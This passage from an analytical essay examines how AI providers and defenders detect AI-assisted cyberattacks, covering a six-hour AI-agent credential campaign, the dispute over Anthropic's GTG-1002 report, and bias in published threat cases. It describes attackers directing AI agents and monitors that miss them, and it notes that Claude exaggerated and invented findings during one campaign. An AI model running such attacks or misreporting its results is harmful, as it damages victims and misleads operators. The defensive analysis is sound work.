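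Other errors push the estimate up. If 100 of the 400 shared servers change address between the scans, an analyst will count each of them as two servers. The overlap falls to 300 and the estimate rises to 1,600. The estimate also rises when servers disappear and new ones replace them, so two scans a month apart would be useless for ARTEX consoles, half of which lasted eight days or less. The scans need to be close together, and the analyst should match servers by something that changes less often than an address, such as a certificate. An analyst who removes honest penetration testers from one list must also remove them from the other.

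A provider can apply the same method to accounts, for example by comparing those it found through payment records with those it found through the content of requests. The estimate can't include attackers who run open-weight models privately, because neither search will find them.

### A campaign built and run in under six hours

Lead time depends on the attacker's speed as well as the defender's. Google Threat Intelligence Group described an extreme case in September 2026. A criminal who apparently wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then planned, built and ran a campaign to collect other organisations' credentials. It took less than six hours and yielded thousands of credentials.

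The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents fixed problems and switched between network addresses without an operator, and the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. CyberInsider reports that Google considered the campaign significant for its speed, not for any new hacking technique. So defenders already knew what signs to look for, but had much less time to act on them.

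Accounts of the case differ on what the six hours include. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* first counts the cloud break-in as part of them, but later applies the figure only to planning, building and running the campaign. If the break-in happened before the six hours began, the organisation whose cloud the attacker used would have had more time to notice it.

The next table estimates which signals could have arrived in time.

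| Signal | Earliest useful moment | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud owner's alert about new machines or unusual activity | Minutes after the activity starts | Nobody reads it, or the activity looks like normal work |
| Honeytoken in the cloud account | When the attacker tests it | The attacker never finds it |
| Model provider's automatic block | While the attacker is planning or building | The requests look like ordinary programming, or the provider cannot see the model |
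| Provider's human investigators | Hours or days later | The campaign is over before they reach the case |
| Internet scan | Hours or weeks later | The address belongs to a legitimate organisation |
| Published indicators | After somebody has investigated | The attacker has moved on |

Only the first three had a good chance, and the cloud owner's alert would have needed a quick response. Suppose that the alert went off immediately but the owner reviewed alerts once a day. The chance that a review fell within the six hours would have been only one in four:

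6 ÷ 24 = 25 per cent

For comparison, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to help them get from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud environment in less than 72 hours. A daily review could have given defenders two or three chances to catch that intrusion. Two cases don't establish a trend, especially since the attackers had different aims, but John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

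For an attack this fast, the cloud owner needs a system that can act automatically, for instance by suspending a newly created credential when someone starts using it to scan third parties' networks. Such a system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so staff should be able to lift a suspension within minutes.

Preparation may also have begun well before the six hours, because the agents followed playbooks that the attacker had written or obtained beforehand. If the attacker wrote them with a commercial model, the model's provider might have had days to notice. CyberInsider describes another case, in which Google found an exposed command-and-control server running a reconnaissance platform called Recon, with its agents' instruction files in open directories. Recon later appeared as a finished dashboard that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Although the finished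 version could work very quickly, defenders had a chance to see the tool before it was finished.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn from a provider's account of its own detection. Anthropic said the group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

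In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The lead time was therefore negative, by up to two weeks, so the campaign is not an example of early detection. An automatic system triggered the investigation.

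Before the attack, the group had built a framework that divided the work among Claude's agents. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part and took the most human effort (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). If the group used Claude to build the framework, that stage might have offered the best chance of early detection. In its report, Anthropic said it was still prototyping early-detection systems for autonomous attacks.

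The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, considered two weeks fast for such a difficult case but slow compared with the attack itself. It said the AI made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic's full report gives a much lower peak rate of "multiple operations per second", which is still far faster than a person could work. Two weeks is 56 times as long as the whole credential campaign that Google described.

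Critics objected mainly to the lack of evidence. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that Anthropic's report contained no indicators and nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already had detections. A security specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, listed what such reports usually include: domains, file hashes, the tools the attackers used and a mapping to ATT&CK. The Stack noted that the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in its own report on a suspected Chinese group using language models.

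Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Even if LeCun were right about Anthropic's motives, that would not show that the attack was invented.

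Klein answered that Anthropic had privately shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI laboratories and that Anthropic had notified the organisations it knew were affected.

Private sharing reasonably answers part of the complaint, because it warned the known victims and gave the companies best placed to find the group elsewhere something to search for. But organisations outside those arrangements still could not check their own records, a problem that *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* raised at the time. Private sharing also doesn't help readers verify the story. Anthropic's report includes none of the recipients' findings, so readers still have to take Anthropic's word for the number of targets, the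 share of work done by AI and the Chinese government's role.

Beaumont's remark about existing detections also implies that, if the group used ordinary hacking tools, the targets could have detected it without knowing anything about AI. Most of the attempted break-ins did fail. Neither Beaumont nor Anthropic says how many targets noticed the attack before Anthropic told them. That number would have been a good measure of how much Anthropic's view as the AI provider added to the targets' own detection.

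Anthropic has since filled some of the gaps. The June 2026 study supplied the number of techniques and tactics that GTG-1002 used. In September, Anthropic published network addresses, domains and other indicators for several new cases, which suggests that it no longer thinks such details must always stay private. Those indicators don't help anyone check the 2025 campaign. (Analysts searching for more should try both spellings, since the September report apparently refers to the same group as GTG-10002.)

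The September report also says that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, partly because free frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of them. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have described, from their own evidence, intrusions that used AI agents. An AI-run espionage campaign is therefore much more plausible than it seemed in November 2025, but the specific claims about GTG-1002 are still just as hard to check.

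### Why published cases are a biased sample

Threat reports describe attackers who were caught, and usually the most interesting ones, as Anthropic's September report did. This is a sensible way to teach defenders something new, but the reports can't be used to calculate recall or precision, because they omit the attackers who were missed and the honest customers who were wrongly flagged.

Detection can also distort what attackers appear to be doing. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it to research targets. If the provider catches 60 per cent of the malware writers and 20 per cent of the researchers, three-quarters of the attackers it catches will be malware writers:

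600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 75 per cent

Only half of attackers use AI for malware, but a reader might conclude that most do. The same caution applies to the finding by Guru and colleagues that 560 of the 832 accounts they studied were used to develop malware. They chose accounts with enough recorded activity to analyse, so the sample may also leave out some of the accounts that Anthropic caught earliest. An account banned after one request would have left very little to study.

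The study found that the share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. If Anthropic got better at finding dangerous attackers, the share would have risen even without any change in what attackers did.

Attackers also choose which provider can observe them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting secrecy would probably have built its own system instead of using Claude, and she suspected that GTG-1002 wanted the publicity. A simpler explanation is that the group thought Claude was better at the work. Groups that avoid American models won't appear in Anthropic's reports, however good its detectors are.

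Laboratory tests avoid some of these problems because the researchers know how many attacks there are. Brown and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary conversations, so they could measure how many attacks their monitor missed and how many ordinary conversations it interrupted. But attackers on a real service may behave differently. Guru and colleagues studied real attackers, but they did not report recall or the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest accounts that Anthropic wrongly flagged.

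Providers could publish more without exposing their methods. A useful report would show how many accounts the provider monitored, flagged and banned, how many of the bans it later reversed, and how many of the attackers it caught had already harmed someone. It could also include the results of seeded tests run by an outside team, with only a general description of the test cases.

Providers can also check their detection against tips from outsiders. If independent researchers report 40 operations and the provider had already found 30 of them, its recall for the kind of operation outsiders report is about 75 per cent. The provider has to record what it knew before each tip arrived, because afterwards it is easy to believe that an existing alert would have led to the same discovery. The Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic would count as a miss, since Anthropic learned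 of it from such a tip.
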